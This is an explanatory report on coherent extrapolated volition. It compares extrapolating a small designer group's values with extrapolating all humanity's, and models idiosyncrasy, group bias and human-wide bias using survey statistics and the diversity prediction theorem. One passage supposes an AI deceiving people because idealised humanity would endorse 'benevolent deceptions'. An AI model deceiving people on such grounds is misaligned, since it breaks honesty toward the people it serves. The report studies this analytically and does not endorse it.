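# Random idiosyncrasy and shared bias when a small group's values are extrapolated

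## What is a narrow value base, and what counts as an error in it?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what an extremely capable artificial intelligence should do if its builders can give it any goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that it should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, but only where those improved wishes agree. He preferred this to programming moral principles directly into it, because a fixed list would preserve its writers' mistakes.

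The proposal takes people's values as its input, so somebody has to decide whose values to use. Yudkowsky's answer was everyone's. Others have asked why the builders shouldn't use their own. In a small group of builders, each person's values will have their own errors, and pooling the values partly cancels these. If the builders resemble each other, they will also have errors in common, which pooling doesn't remove. To compare the two kinds of error, we need some definitions and an answer to the awkward question of what a set of values could be wrong about.

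### Extrapolated volition and the extrapolation base

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article on Arbital, explains extrapolation with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice. You find lemonade but no orange juice in the refrigerator, so you bring the lemonade, reasoning that your friend would have asked for it if they had known what was there. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by taking your model of how they decide, giving it better information, and acting on the result.

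A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. It can differ from what they ask for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is box A while his volition is box B. Better information is the simplest improvement, and Arbital adds two more. The first is time to consider more arguments. A person bent on revenge against the Capulets might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The second is self-knowledge. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing how much bitterness toward the wearers drives the campaign.

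To extend extrapolation from one person to humankind, CEV acts where people's extrapolated volitions cohere and otherwise leaves them alone. For example, if nearly everyone, on reflection, would rather not be killed by a runaway machine, the AI prevents that, but it doesn't intervene over pizza toppings if people would still disagree about them. Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them. He allowed that a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one of 60%.

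The extrapolation base is the set of people whose values are extrapolated. Arbital's base is every human now alive, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead, other mammals and any intelligent life elsewhere, partly because they can still be included if the extrapolated volitions of living people favour it.

A narrow value base is a small group, such as the AI's designers, whose values are extrapolated. In the LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it makes the case for the narrowest possible base, a single person. If Yudkowsky wants the AI to look at humanity and infer its best wishes, cousin_it asks, why can't he have it look at *him* and infer his best idea of how to fulfil humanity's wishes? A designer who sincerely cares about other people already has that care among his values, so on this view naming everyone else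 in the specification adds nothing.

Replying to cousin_it's post, jimrandomh granted that one person's volition might contain a pointer to everyone's, but said it would also contain plenty of other, poorly understood material that is "substantially random", some of it bound to be bad. In his worst case, the designer has a stroke shortly before the AI reads his mind. DanArmak expected any group working on CEV to prefer its own members' volition to humanity's, and sketched a deal in which Yudkowsky and ten supporters each get an eleventh of the universe. Another commenter liked the idea of a base made up of the project's volunteers and donors, who seemed well-meaning, and was less sure about "all of humanity".

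*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, another LessWrong post, proposed a middle course with science Nobel laureates as the base. Its author ruled out a single person, who might be a psychopath, and noted that the law of large numbers reduces this danger in a larger group. The author considered the laureates' similarity an advantage, since people with few conflicting goals should give the AI a clearer answer, but conceded that they might all come under the influence of one person or ideology. A commenter thought the author had underestimated what could go wrong with a "demographically, neurologically and ideologically similar group with unusually large egos".

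Those threads cover both parts of the problem, but only qualitatively. Adding more people would dilute Jimrandomh's "substantially random" material and the psychopath's influence, but adding more laureates would not dilute an ideology that all the laureates share.

### Random idiosyncrasy, group bias and human-wide bias

Suppose five designers, Ana, Boris, Chen, Dina and Emil, each answer one moral question: what share of income should a comfortably-off person give to strangers in need? Suppose also that the correct answer is 20%. The numbers are invented, and whether such a question has a correct answer comes up below. To keep things simple, take the answers to be the ones these people would give after extrapolation, and let the AI average them. (Real CEV would look for coherence, which is messier than an average.)

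If every living human answered the question, the average would be 15%. This shortfall of 5 points is human-wide bias, which every group of living humans has, maybe because all of us find it easier to care about people nearby than about people far away. The average among people like the designers, who are well-paid engineers in one city and have read the same books, is only 10%. The additional 5 points are group bias, which differs between groups. Human-wide bias and group bias together make up shared bias, the part of the error that all members of the group have in common.

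Random idiosyncrasy is the part of a member's error that remains after subtracting the shared bias, and it is independent of the other members' errors. Emil's might come from going hungry as a child, and Ana's from once giving to a charity that turned out to be a fraud.

| Member | Answer (%) | Total error | Human-wide bias | Group bias | Random idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | −16 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
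| Boris | 9 | −11 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Chen | 10 | −10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Dina | 13 | −7 | −5 | −5 | +3 |
| Emil | 19 | −1 | −5 | −5 | +9 |
| Average | 11 | −9 | −5 | −5 | +1 |

The idiosyncrasies range from −6 to +9 and average +1. Averaging does not reduce the shared bias, so the group still ends up 9 points short. Emil seems to be the eccentric on the team, but he is the only one close to the correct answer, because his idiosyncrasy happens to offset the bias he shares with the others.

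Putting the five in separate rooms and having them answer in secret would stop Boris from copying Ana, but it would not make their answers independent or change the −10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, an entry on mathematical results about when groups decide correctly, explains that people who never influence one another can still err together because the same causes act on all of them. Its examples are shared evidence, shared influences on how people see a problem (a common language, common concepts or methods), and shared circumstances such as a hot or noisy room. The designers' books and salaries are also causes of this kind.

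Whether an error counts as group bias or idiosyncrasy also depends on who else is in the group. On the design team, the 5-point shortfall Ana shares with other engineers is group bias, and adding more engineers won't dilute it. If she instead sat on a panel whose other members were chosen by lottery from all over the world, her shortfall would not help predict their errors. It would then be part of her idiosyncrasy, and adding more panellists would dilute it.

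Human-wide bias is the hardest of the three to picture because everyone has it. Yudkowsky approaches it through history. Segregated buses were within living memory when he wrote, and he asks which present-day practice people will come to see as a crime, though it is now as normal to us as slavery once was to others. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. We can call this a group bias because we can compare the Greeks with other groups, but a Greek who had only ever met Greeks could not have told it apart from a bias of the whole species.

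The three-way split is an idealisation because it assumes that every member carries exactly the same shared bias. Real groups contain factions whose members share some errors with each other and fewer with the rest. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, points out that human judgments form multiple clusters grounded in incompatible values, and that a single moderate answer can hide this. If half of humanity would say 0% and the other half 30%, the average is 15%, an answer nobody would give. Measuring how strongly errors correlate deals with partly shared errors reasonably well, but it helps less with incompatible values, because the average may then be the wrong thing to care about.

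### What Yudkowsky and Arbital say about statistics, and why they want a wide base

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay uses some terms that sound like those above. He uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events or on facts that nobody can compute, your volition about bananas has spread. In a more serious example, he says that if Fred were educated for years until he could design an AI himself, different possible versions of Fred would probably design different AIs.

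Spread is easy to confuse with random idiosyncrasy. Spread is how hard it is to predict what a person would want, while idiosyncrasy is how far what they would want lies from the standard, for reasons of their own. Emil's 19% could be perfectly predictable, with no spread, and still contain 9 points of idiosyncrasy.

Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing the statistics of groups in the fifth question and answer at the end of the essay. The questioner asks what happens if a model of a person detailed enough to be useful would itself be a person, which would raise ethical problems. Yudkowsky replies that the AI might have to use coarser models, and that this may limit how well it can predict any individual. He thinks it might still be possible to predict some of a population's coherent volitions with much greater statistical reliability than a single person's. For example, an AI might be 99%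 confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. But he calls it impossible, barring some trick he hasn't thought of, to predict that you in particular will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now.

In the same answer he worries that the ban on sentient simulations "might create systematic biases". The ban could stop the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions. His example is the question of what counts as a sentient simulation, which the ban itself depends on.

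In this passage, the essay describes both random error, which shrinks as the number of people grows, and systematic error, which doesn't. Both are errors in the AI's prediction of what people would want. A pollster can forecast a referendum to within a tenth of a point without showing that the voters chose well. Similarly, an AI that extrapolated our five designers flawlessly would report 11%, which in the example is wrong by 9 points. The passage therefore supports the claim that a larger base has more predictable values, but not that it has better ones.

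Yudkowsky and Arbital argue for including everyone mainly on other grounds. One is fairness. Yudkowsky writes that AI programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Arbital's more informal version is that a project extrapolating only its own friends is being a jerk to everybody else. The other is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. In Arbital's example, Alice and Bob each want the AI to run on their own extrapolated volition. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, Alice must persuade them that her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs, and at that point they may as well all settle on extrapolating everyone. Arbital calls this the obvious Schelling point, the option people converge on without having to bargain.

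A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that equal weighting is so obvious a choice. A rich person could propose weights that follow current influence, and someone old-fashioned could propose counting everyone who ever lived. Equal weights would also massively cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems unlikely to keep them from defecting. This dispute is about power and consent, and would continue even if the designers' values were flawless.

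Anthropic later addressed the same concern in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. The document bars Claude from helping small groups concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic itself makes the request. It lists process, accountability and transparency as tests of legitimacy, but not whether the group has good values.

One passage in Yudkowsky does come closer to discussing moral error. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who have become cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, asks what advice he would give them, and resolves to take it himself. They would fear that he bears "too deeply the stamp" of his own mistakes, and would tell him to extrapolate and to include the whole world. In this report's terms, the worry is about group bias, because each side suspects the other of errors that people of its kind share and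 can't see. But Yudkowsky uses the story to find rules that hostile parties could both accept, and he doesn't estimate how large such errors are or how much of them a wider base would remove.

### What the error is measured against

The example stipulated that 20% was correct. In real life, we need a standard for what makes an answer correct, and which of the three kinds of error can occur depends on the standard we choose. The literature uses at least three. The table applies each one to the five designers, still assuming that the extrapolation itself works.

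| Standard | Correct answer in the example | Human-wide bias | Group bias | Random idiosyncrasy in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moral truth independent of the group | 20% | −5 | −5 | +1 |
| What all humanity's extrapolated volition would say | 15% | 0 by definition | −5 | +1 |
| The group's own fully informed volition | 11% | drops out | drops out | drops out; only faults in the extrapolation could remain |

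If there is a moral truth independent of the group, all three kinds of error can exist. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes how people who believe in such truths see moral reflection. They treat it as a way of seeking truth, checking whether their judgments track objective moral facts and correcting them by testing moral hypotheses against evidence of harm, rights and the like. *Bounded Morality* (2026) gives a related account in which people approximate an ideal standard with limited mental resources. Some use those resources to distinguish more of the beings affected, others to trace consequences further. Two people with identical underlying values can therefore disagree, and one can score each by how far they fall short of what an unlimited reasoner would conclude. Shared bias might arise if designers were all trained to save effort in the same place, because they would all miss the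 same things.

Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a moral truth. He wrote that extrapolation will find any chain of moral logic so compelling that every open-minded human must follow it, though he thought such a chain unlikely to exist.

The second standard is the extrapolated volition of all humanity. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) interprets CEV as a standard whose criterion of correctness "is still what humanity would want". By that criterion, everyone alive today may be mistaken about anything on which they would change their minds if they knew more. But a leaning that every group has, and that survives full extrapolation, is not an error, so human-wide bias is zero by definition. The *Position* paper gives the case of an idealised humanity that endorses certain benevolent deceptions. An AI following CEV would then deceive, and the standard would not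 count this as an error.

On the second standard, a narrow base is literally a sample of humanity. The five designers are roughly like five survey respondents from an electorate, all picked in a single office. Their values deviate from humanity's through sampling error, plus any bias from selecting them all in one place. The statistical treatment fits this standard best because the correct answer is itself a fact about a population.

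This definition applies only where the population has an answer. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want on some questions, and conceivably on all of them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. Where there is no endpoint, a group has nothing to deviate from, so "group bias" is undefined rather than zero.

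Even CEV's own advocates probably do not fully accept the second standard. Yudkowsky says that a CEV would have no moral authority, that the extrapolation of humankind might be wrong, and that he would decline to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them. Arbital considers a scenario in which 90% of humanity are "selfish bastards" who, after any reasonable extrapolation, would cheerfully permit the creation and enslavement of artificial people. As a check, it proposes extrapolating the project's contributors separately and giving their joint volition a single yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. This veto makes sense only if that result can be wrong by some measure other than humanity's extrapolated volition, because otherwise using it could only introduce a mistake.

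Arbital offers another measure, which leads toward the third standard. On its account of ethics, the meaning of "right" for a given speaker is determined by that speaker's own extrapolated volition. Applied to a team, the standard becomes the team's own fully informed volition. If the designers would still say 11% after learning every fact and hearing every argument, then 11% is correct *for them*. Any leaning they started with either disappears under full information or turns out to have been right all along, so neither group bias nor human-wide bias in the starting values counts as an error. There is also no sampling, because the five designers are the entire population of interest.

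The only errors left are faults in the extrapolation. The AI might misread Chen's value as 15% instead of 10%, which would raise the average by one point, and by much less in a larger group. Or its method might read everyone 2 points too low, which would lower the average by 2 points regardless of the group's size. Yudkowsky describes these two kinds of error in his fifth answer. Anyone who holds the third standard can treat his remarks on statistics as covering the whole subject.

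### If there are no moral facts, is "bias" only difference?

One objection is that if no moral facts exist, a group's "bias" is only its difference from some other group, and calling it an error means taking sides. Commenters argued about this under cousin_it's post. Jimrandomh had proposed that we should reject a value if it exists only through historical accident and attachment to the status quo, and if any society without it would reject it once it was explained. Cousin_it answered that this argument would let us throw out nearly every value we have, and that there is no objective morality to appeal to. DanArmak added the example of a believer brought up to worship one god, who knows that a swap at birth would have made them worship another and is no less devout for knowing it. The believer is missing no information, so an outsider who calls the devotion a group bias hasn't identified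 a mistake.

Some recent work makes a version of this objection to CEV directly. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) classes CEV under what it calls Mistake Theory, the view that there is something "true and deep" underneath human disagreement to be discovered, either a correct way to reason or a coherent set of values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise finds it unhelpful to base the study of AI alignment on a hidden goal shared by all of humanity. Without such a goal, there is no 15% for the designers to fall short of, only different people giving different answers.

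Jury theorems face the same difficulty, because they describe how often a group is *correct*, which has no meaning if there is no correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concedes that judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and that both the existence and the nature of correctness are controversial for moral judgments. But it denies that the theorems need an objective morality. A standard that people have constructed, as a shared social fact, is enough, provided they constructed it before the decision. The theorems require that the right answer doesn't depend on which group decides, how large the group is, how it deliberates or how it combines its votes.

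This seems right, and it requires less than the objectors suppose. A bridge inspector can make mistakes about the building code even though people made up the code. But how fully this answers the objection differs between the standards.

The group's own informed volition fails the requirement because the standard changes with the group. Five engineers and five billion people could each match their own standard perfectly, so no result about group size can favour either. Humanity's extrapolated volition can meet the requirement if the extrapolation procedure is fixed before a narrow base is compared with a wide one. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable ways of setting up the extrapolation might settle into different stable results, each best by its own criteria. If they do, there is no single fact about what humanity would want until somebody fixes the procedure. Designers who choose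 the base and the procedure together therefore help set the standard by which their base is judged.

The reply also has a limit that the entry does not dwell on. A standard that a society constructs will contain that society's leanings. If all living people care too little about distant strangers and also write the standard, then caring that little is correct by that standard. We can therefore use a constructed standard to identify random idiosyncrasy and group bias in a narrow base as errors, but not a bias that everybody has. Anyone who worries about human-wide bias needs a standard that does not come from present-day humans alone.

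Someone who isn't persuaded by any of this can still want a wide base as a way to avoid conflict. That argument depends only on the prediction that people left out of a powerful project will try to stop it, not on moral facts or a standard for checking whose values are correct.

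## Why does random error shrink as a group grows while shared bias stays?

Suppose someone has fixed a standard, so that every answer misses it by a definite amount. In the example of the five designers, averaging nearly cancelled the idiosyncrasies and left the shared bias untouched. Those numbers were invented, but a little algebra gives the same pattern for a group of any size. We can also use it to work out how large a group has to be before shared bias becomes a bigger problem than idiosyncrasy.

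### The expected error of an average

Call the standard θ. Each member's answer is then

answer = θ + B + e

where B is the shared bias and e is the member's idiosyncrasy. The idiosyncrasies are independent of each other and average zero over the kind of people the group comes from. Their variance, which is their average squared size, is σ². Its square root σ is roughly how far a typical member strays from the others.

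Averaging n answers gives θ + B + ē, where ē is the mean of the n idiosyncrasies. B is unchanged because the average of n copies of a number is that number. The group's error is therefore B + ē, and its square is B² + 2Bē + ē².

Now average this over all the ways the group's members could have turned out. The middle term disappears because ē averages zero. For the last term, the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n idiosyncrasies has variance nσ². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. So

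expected squared error of the group = B² + σ²/n

If B = 3 and σ = 10 percentage points, the spread of individual quirks is over three times as large as the bias that everyone shares.

| Group size | From shared bias (B²) | From idiosyncrasy (σ²/n) | Expected squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 9 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
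| 1,000 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

Going from one person to ten removes 90 units of squared error, and going from ten to a hundred removes 9 more. Adding everyone else on Earth, if they shared the same bias, could remove only the last unit of random error, and the 9 units from the shared bias would remain.

The crossover size is the group size above which shared bias contributes more error than idiosyncrasy. Setting B² equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives σ²/B², which here is 100/9, or about 11. The crossover size is quite sensitive to both quantities because the formula squares them. Halving the shared bias to 1.5 raises it to 44, and doubling the bias to 6 lowers it to just under 3. The five designers had a shared bias of 10 points and idiosyncrasies of about 5, so their crossover size is about 0.25, which means shared bias was already the larger problem for each designer alone.

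Growing a group beyond the crossover size can still be worthwhile. In the table, growing from 11 to 100 members cuts the squared error from 18 to 10. But at 11 members, half of the remaining error is shared bias, which recruiting more of the same kind of people cannot reduce.

An informal survey reported in *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this flattening among real people. Nearly 7,000 readers guessed a distance whose true value was 2,487 km. The typical individual was off by 918 km and the typical pair by 714 km. If the errors had been independent and free of shared bias, pairing people should have divided the error by about √2, to roughly 650 km. Pairing helped less than that, though the comparison is loose because the post combined the guesses with geometric means.

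Replacing the mean with the median or the trimmed mean (which drops the extreme answers first) does not remove B. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show why in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. With all three methods, adding a constant to every answer adds the same constant to the result, and shared bias is such a constant. The designers' median answer is Chen's 10%, which is 10 points short, so switching from the mean to the median slightly increases their error. Majority voting between fixed options works differently and needs separate treatment.

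Removing B requires information from outside the answers, such as a set of questions whose correct answers are already known. Such questions are hard to find when the subject is morality.

### The effective number of members

Survey statisticians faced a version of this problem because it is cheaper to interview fifty women in one village than one woman in each of fifty villages. But neighbours resemble each other, so you learn less about the country from the fifty interviews in one village. Leslie Kish measured this loss with the design effect, a term the United Nations Statistics Division credits him with coining in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size.

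Kish, Groves and Krotki's *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1976) opens with a short derivation of the formula by Maurice Kendall, who directed the survey programme. It carries over to groups of designers. Let v be the variance of one person's error, and let ρ be the error correlation, which runs from 0 if one member's error tells you nothing about another's to 1 if it tells you everything. The variance of the sum of n errors has two parts. The n individual variances contribute nv, and the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different members contribute ρv each. Dividing the total by n² gives

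variance of the group's average = v[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

As n grows, the term containing n shrinks toward zero and ρv remains. The two terms are equal when n = (1−ρ)/ρ, which is the crossover size in terms of correlation.

The same formula tells us how many independent people the group is worth. The average of m independent people has variance v/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

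effective number of members = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The effective number stays below 1/ρ however large n gets. When ρ = 0.1, that limit is ten. A hundred people count as about nine, and a thousand count as 9.9.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 members count as | 100 members count as | Ceiling (1/ρ) | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 9 |
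| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 between two people has little effect, since the pair still gives about as much information as 1.8 independent people. The same correlation matters more in larger groups because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Kish and his colleagues give the example of a survey with clusters of 50 interviews and a correlation of 0.10 within them. The design effect is 5.9, so each cluster gives about as much information as eight and a half independent interviews.

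Kendall also warns in the foreword that a survey has a separate design effect for each variable. Kish and colleagues found that the correlations within a single survey could differ by a factor of 100 from one variable to another. The same is likely true of a design team. Its members might have strongly correlated errors about what people owe to strangers and nearly independent ones about what adult children owe to their parents, and a single ρ for "the team's values" would hide that difference.

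Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied the idea to expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They modelled sources whose estimation errors depend on one another, especially errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". When the errors of every pair of experts have the same correlation, their formula for the equivalent number of independent experts is the effective-number formula above.

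Experts' opinions can be correlated even if the experts never talk to each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model in which every expert sees the same cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, forms a weighted average of them and adds some noise. If two experts both weight all the cues equally, their opinions have a correlation of 1/(1+δ), where δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noise-free opinion. The correlation is 0.5 when the two variances are equal and rises to 1 when there is no noise, so only noise makes experts with the same evidence and method differ. The designers who had read the same books are close to this case.

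The correlation in that model is between opinions, whereas ρ here is between errors. Two good doctors agree about most patients because they are both right, and that agreement is not a problem. Broomell and Budescu also assume in a footnote that the experts are unbiased. They report, from earlier work by Hogarth, that a new expert adds more by lowering the average correlation in the group than by having the best individual record. A team of like-minded designers may therefore gain the most from adding an outsider, even a mediocre one.

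### What the correlation leaves out

The formulas B² + σ²/n and v[ρ + (1−ρ)/n] have the same shape, but the part that stays as the group grows is a fixed offset in the first and comes from correlation in the second. Since the derivation with B assumed that the members' idiosyncrasies were independent, and therefore uncorrelated, we need to explain how both formulas can describe the same group.

Whether members' errors are correlated depends on whether we take the group as given. Once the five designers are on the team, their shared bias is a constant of −10. If you know that bias, you can't infer anything about Boris's error from learning that Ana is a further 6 points low. But suppose a lottery picks one team from many, some made up of engineers and others of farmers or nurses, and you see only one member's answer, which is far too low. That answer makes it more likely that the lottery picked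 a team that leans low, so you should expect the next member to be low too. Members' errors are correlated in this case because they share the team's bias.

To put this into symbols, split B into human-wide bias H, which is the same for every team, and group bias, which averages zero across teams and has variance τ². For a team chosen by lottery,

expected squared error = H² + τ² + σ²/n

One person's error varies around H with variance v = τ² + σ², and two members of the same team share only the τ² part, so ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Substituting this into the correlation formula gives τ² + σ²/n, which lacks only the H² term of the other formula. *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides by Scott Page, gives a complete version, in which a group's expected squared error is the squared bias, plus 1/n times the variance, plus (n−1)/n times the covariance between members.

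The designers' example shows why group bias has to be treated as one draw from many. Their human-wide bias and group bias were both −5, which gives a shared bias of −10 and a square of 100. A different team with a group bias of +5 would have no shared bias, because its group bias would cancel the human-wide one. If a lottery picks each team half the time, the average squared bias is 50, which is 25 for H² plus 25 for τ². The formula therefore gives the correct average for the lottery, but not the squared bias of either team. Somebody who has already hired the engineers needs B, the shared bias of that particular team.

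ρ doesn't capture human-wide bias, because a correlation measures how errors vary together and a bias that is the same in every team doesn't vary. The next table uses the example with σ = 10 and an irreducible error of 9, and changes only the source of the 9.

| Source of the 9 | ρ | Crossover size calculated from ρ | Actual crossover size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All group bias | 0.083 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 from group bias, 4 from human-wide bias | 0.048 | 20 | 11 |
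| All human-wide bias | 0 | none | 11 |

In the last row, even a very large group would miss by 3 points, but a researcher who compared many teams would find perfectly independent errors and conclude that a large enough group could reach any desired accuracy. A measured ρ therefore understates how much error the members share, unless human-wide bias is zero. Kendall similarly distinguishes sampling errors in surveys from errors that would remain in a complete census, such as inaccurate data, and warns that the latter can matter just as much.

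How much this matters depends on the standard used to measure error. If the standard is humanity's own extrapolated volition, humanity as a whole can't be biased relative to it, so ρ leaves nothing out. If the standard is a moral truth independent of what people want, ρ doesn't measure how far humanity as a whole is from it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment shows all of these parts in real data, with language models (AI systems that produce text) in place of people. The researchers asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, about 350 times per question for each model. A team consisted of up to 30 separate answers from the same model. After the average for each question and experimental run was subtracted, the leftover errors of two team members were practically uncorrelated (correlations ranged from −0.010 to +0.032). Across questions, however, the errors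 of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, because each model went wrong on particular questions in the same way every time. The questions here correspond to the teams in the lottery.

A correlation that high makes a team of 30 worth about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%, whereas averaging answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. The models also had an overall bias that ρ did not measure. In the main data set, all fifteen models overestimated on average, ten of them clearly, and averaging across the models did not reduce this bias. A correction learned from questions with known answers could remove it, but did not remove the errors specific to each question.

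Thirty answers from one model are much more alike than answers from thirty people, so 0.906 can't be used as an estimate for human groups. The result is still useful because it shows that errors can look independent in one comparison and almost identical in another, depending on what is held fixed.

Fortuna and Bertalanič caution against treating a low ρ as good news, because noisier members lower ρ without lowering the shared error. With B = 3 again, this time as group bias, doubling every member's σ from 10 to 20 lowers the correlation from 0.083 to 0.022, and a hundred members then count as 31 independent people instead of 11. Yet the group's expected squared error rises from 10 to 13. The effective number is how many independent people, each as inaccurate as the group's own members, would match the group's accuracy, so it can rise simply because the members got worse.

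### The diversity prediction identity

Page is better known for a formula that needs no assumptions about bias or correlation. He calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

Suppose three people answer 60, 70 and 80 and the standard is 50. Their squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average 466.7. Their answers lie 10, 0 and 10 away from their mean of 70, so the variance is 200/3, or 66.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 400, the square of the group's 20-point error.

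The identity follows from splitting each person's error into their deviation from the group's mean plus the mean's deviation from the standard. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero. This leaves the variance plus the group's squared error. The proof uses no probability, so the identity holds for any list of numbers and any standard. In expectation, the average individual squared error is B² + σ² and the variance of the answers is σ² − σ²/n, so their difference is B² + σ²/n, which agrees with the earlier formula.

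Page illustrates the identity with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The individuals' average squared error was 2,956.0 and the variance of their guesses was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. Nearly all of the individual error came from disagreement, which averaging removes. For the five designers, the average squared error was 105.4 and the variance was 24.4, so the group's squared error was 81. Averaging left most of the error in place because the variance was a small part of it.

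Reia and Fontanari (2020) explain in *Wisdom of crowds* why adding diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the group's error, despite the minus sign. The variance and the individual errors come from the same answers, so you can't change one and hold the other fixed. If the three people had answered 40, 70 and 100, the variance would have risen ninefold to 600, but the average individual error would have risen to 1,000, leaving the group's error at 400. Romaniega (2023) likewise argues that "ability" and "diversity" play unequal roles in the identity. If every individual answer is correct, the group's average must be too, but even large disagreement doesn't guarantee an accurate average.

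Reia and Fontanari also examined economists' forecasts of US gross domestic product, collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1968, with about 37 forecasters per round. Forecasts with more disagreement tended to have larger group errors, presumably because some quarters are hard for everyone to predict. Over nearly 10,000 forecasts of several economic indicators, the group average beat every individual less than 2% of the time and most individuals less than 70% of the time. In simulations with unbiased forecasters, the average almost always beat most individuals. The identity guarantees only that the group's squared error won't exceed the individuals' average squared error, which a few terrible forecasts can raise a lot.

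Even this result depends on how we measure error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, explains that the average answer is expected to beat a randomly picked one under any strictly convex measure, meaning roughly one where each further point of error counts for more than the last. Squared error is strictly convex but plain distance is not, so when everyone errs on the same side, the average answer is no closer than a randomly picked one is expected to be. The three people who answered 60, 70 and 80 missed by 10, 20 and 30, an average of 20, and their mean answer also misses by 20.

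Averaging can even make the result worse. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, so that each further point adds less, the three individuals have an average penalty of 4.37, while their mean has a penalty of 4.47. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Error of Crowds*, used this kind of penalty to argue that the mathematics of averaging is a poor model of why people should share their thoughts. Even someone facing such a penalty would not want to isolate themselves from others, so the benefit of exchanging arguments must come from something other than averaging. This seems right, and it matters for extrapolation, where people are supposed to hear new arguments before anyone combines their answers.

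The right way to measure error in a powerful AI's values depends on how much worse large moral mistakes are than small ones. Squared error fits the belief that one large mistake is worse than several small ones. Someone who thinks that any departure from the standard is already nearly as bad as possible should use a measure that levels off as the departure grows, and will see less benefit in pooling the values of a group with a shared bias.

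### When averaging still beats picking one person

If every member of a group has the same bias B and the same σ, averaging their values gives a lower expected squared error than using one member's values, the alternative cousin_it proposed. A random member's expected squared error is B² + σ², and the group's is B² + σ²/n. The difference is σ²(1 − 1/n), which doesn't depend on B. For ten people with σ = 10, averaging reduces the error by 90 whether the shared bias is 3 (from 109 to 19) or 30 (from 1,000 to 910). A larger shared bias only makes this reduction a smaller fraction of the error.

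Members of a real group differ in bias and skill, and someone may have an idea of who is best. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied this more general case, allowing judgments to be both biased and dependent. They call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected error than that of a member picked at random, where the pick may favour some members. If every member is equally likely to be picked, the simple average does at least as well as the pick. The average can do worse if the pick favours the right people, but they found it hard to beat because one would have to pick a highly skilled judge almost every time.

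Averaging compares less favourably for the designers. Their average has a squared error of 81, while Emil's is 1 and the other four members' errors average 131.5. Someone who picks Emil more than about 39% of the time, and otherwise picks at random among the rest, will do better than the average. Picking at random from all five would choose him 20% of the time, so beating the average takes only a moderate ability to spot the best member. This is because most of the group's error is shared bias, so averaging can remove little of it. However, the person picking has to know to favour Emil, who looks eccentric to his colleagues.

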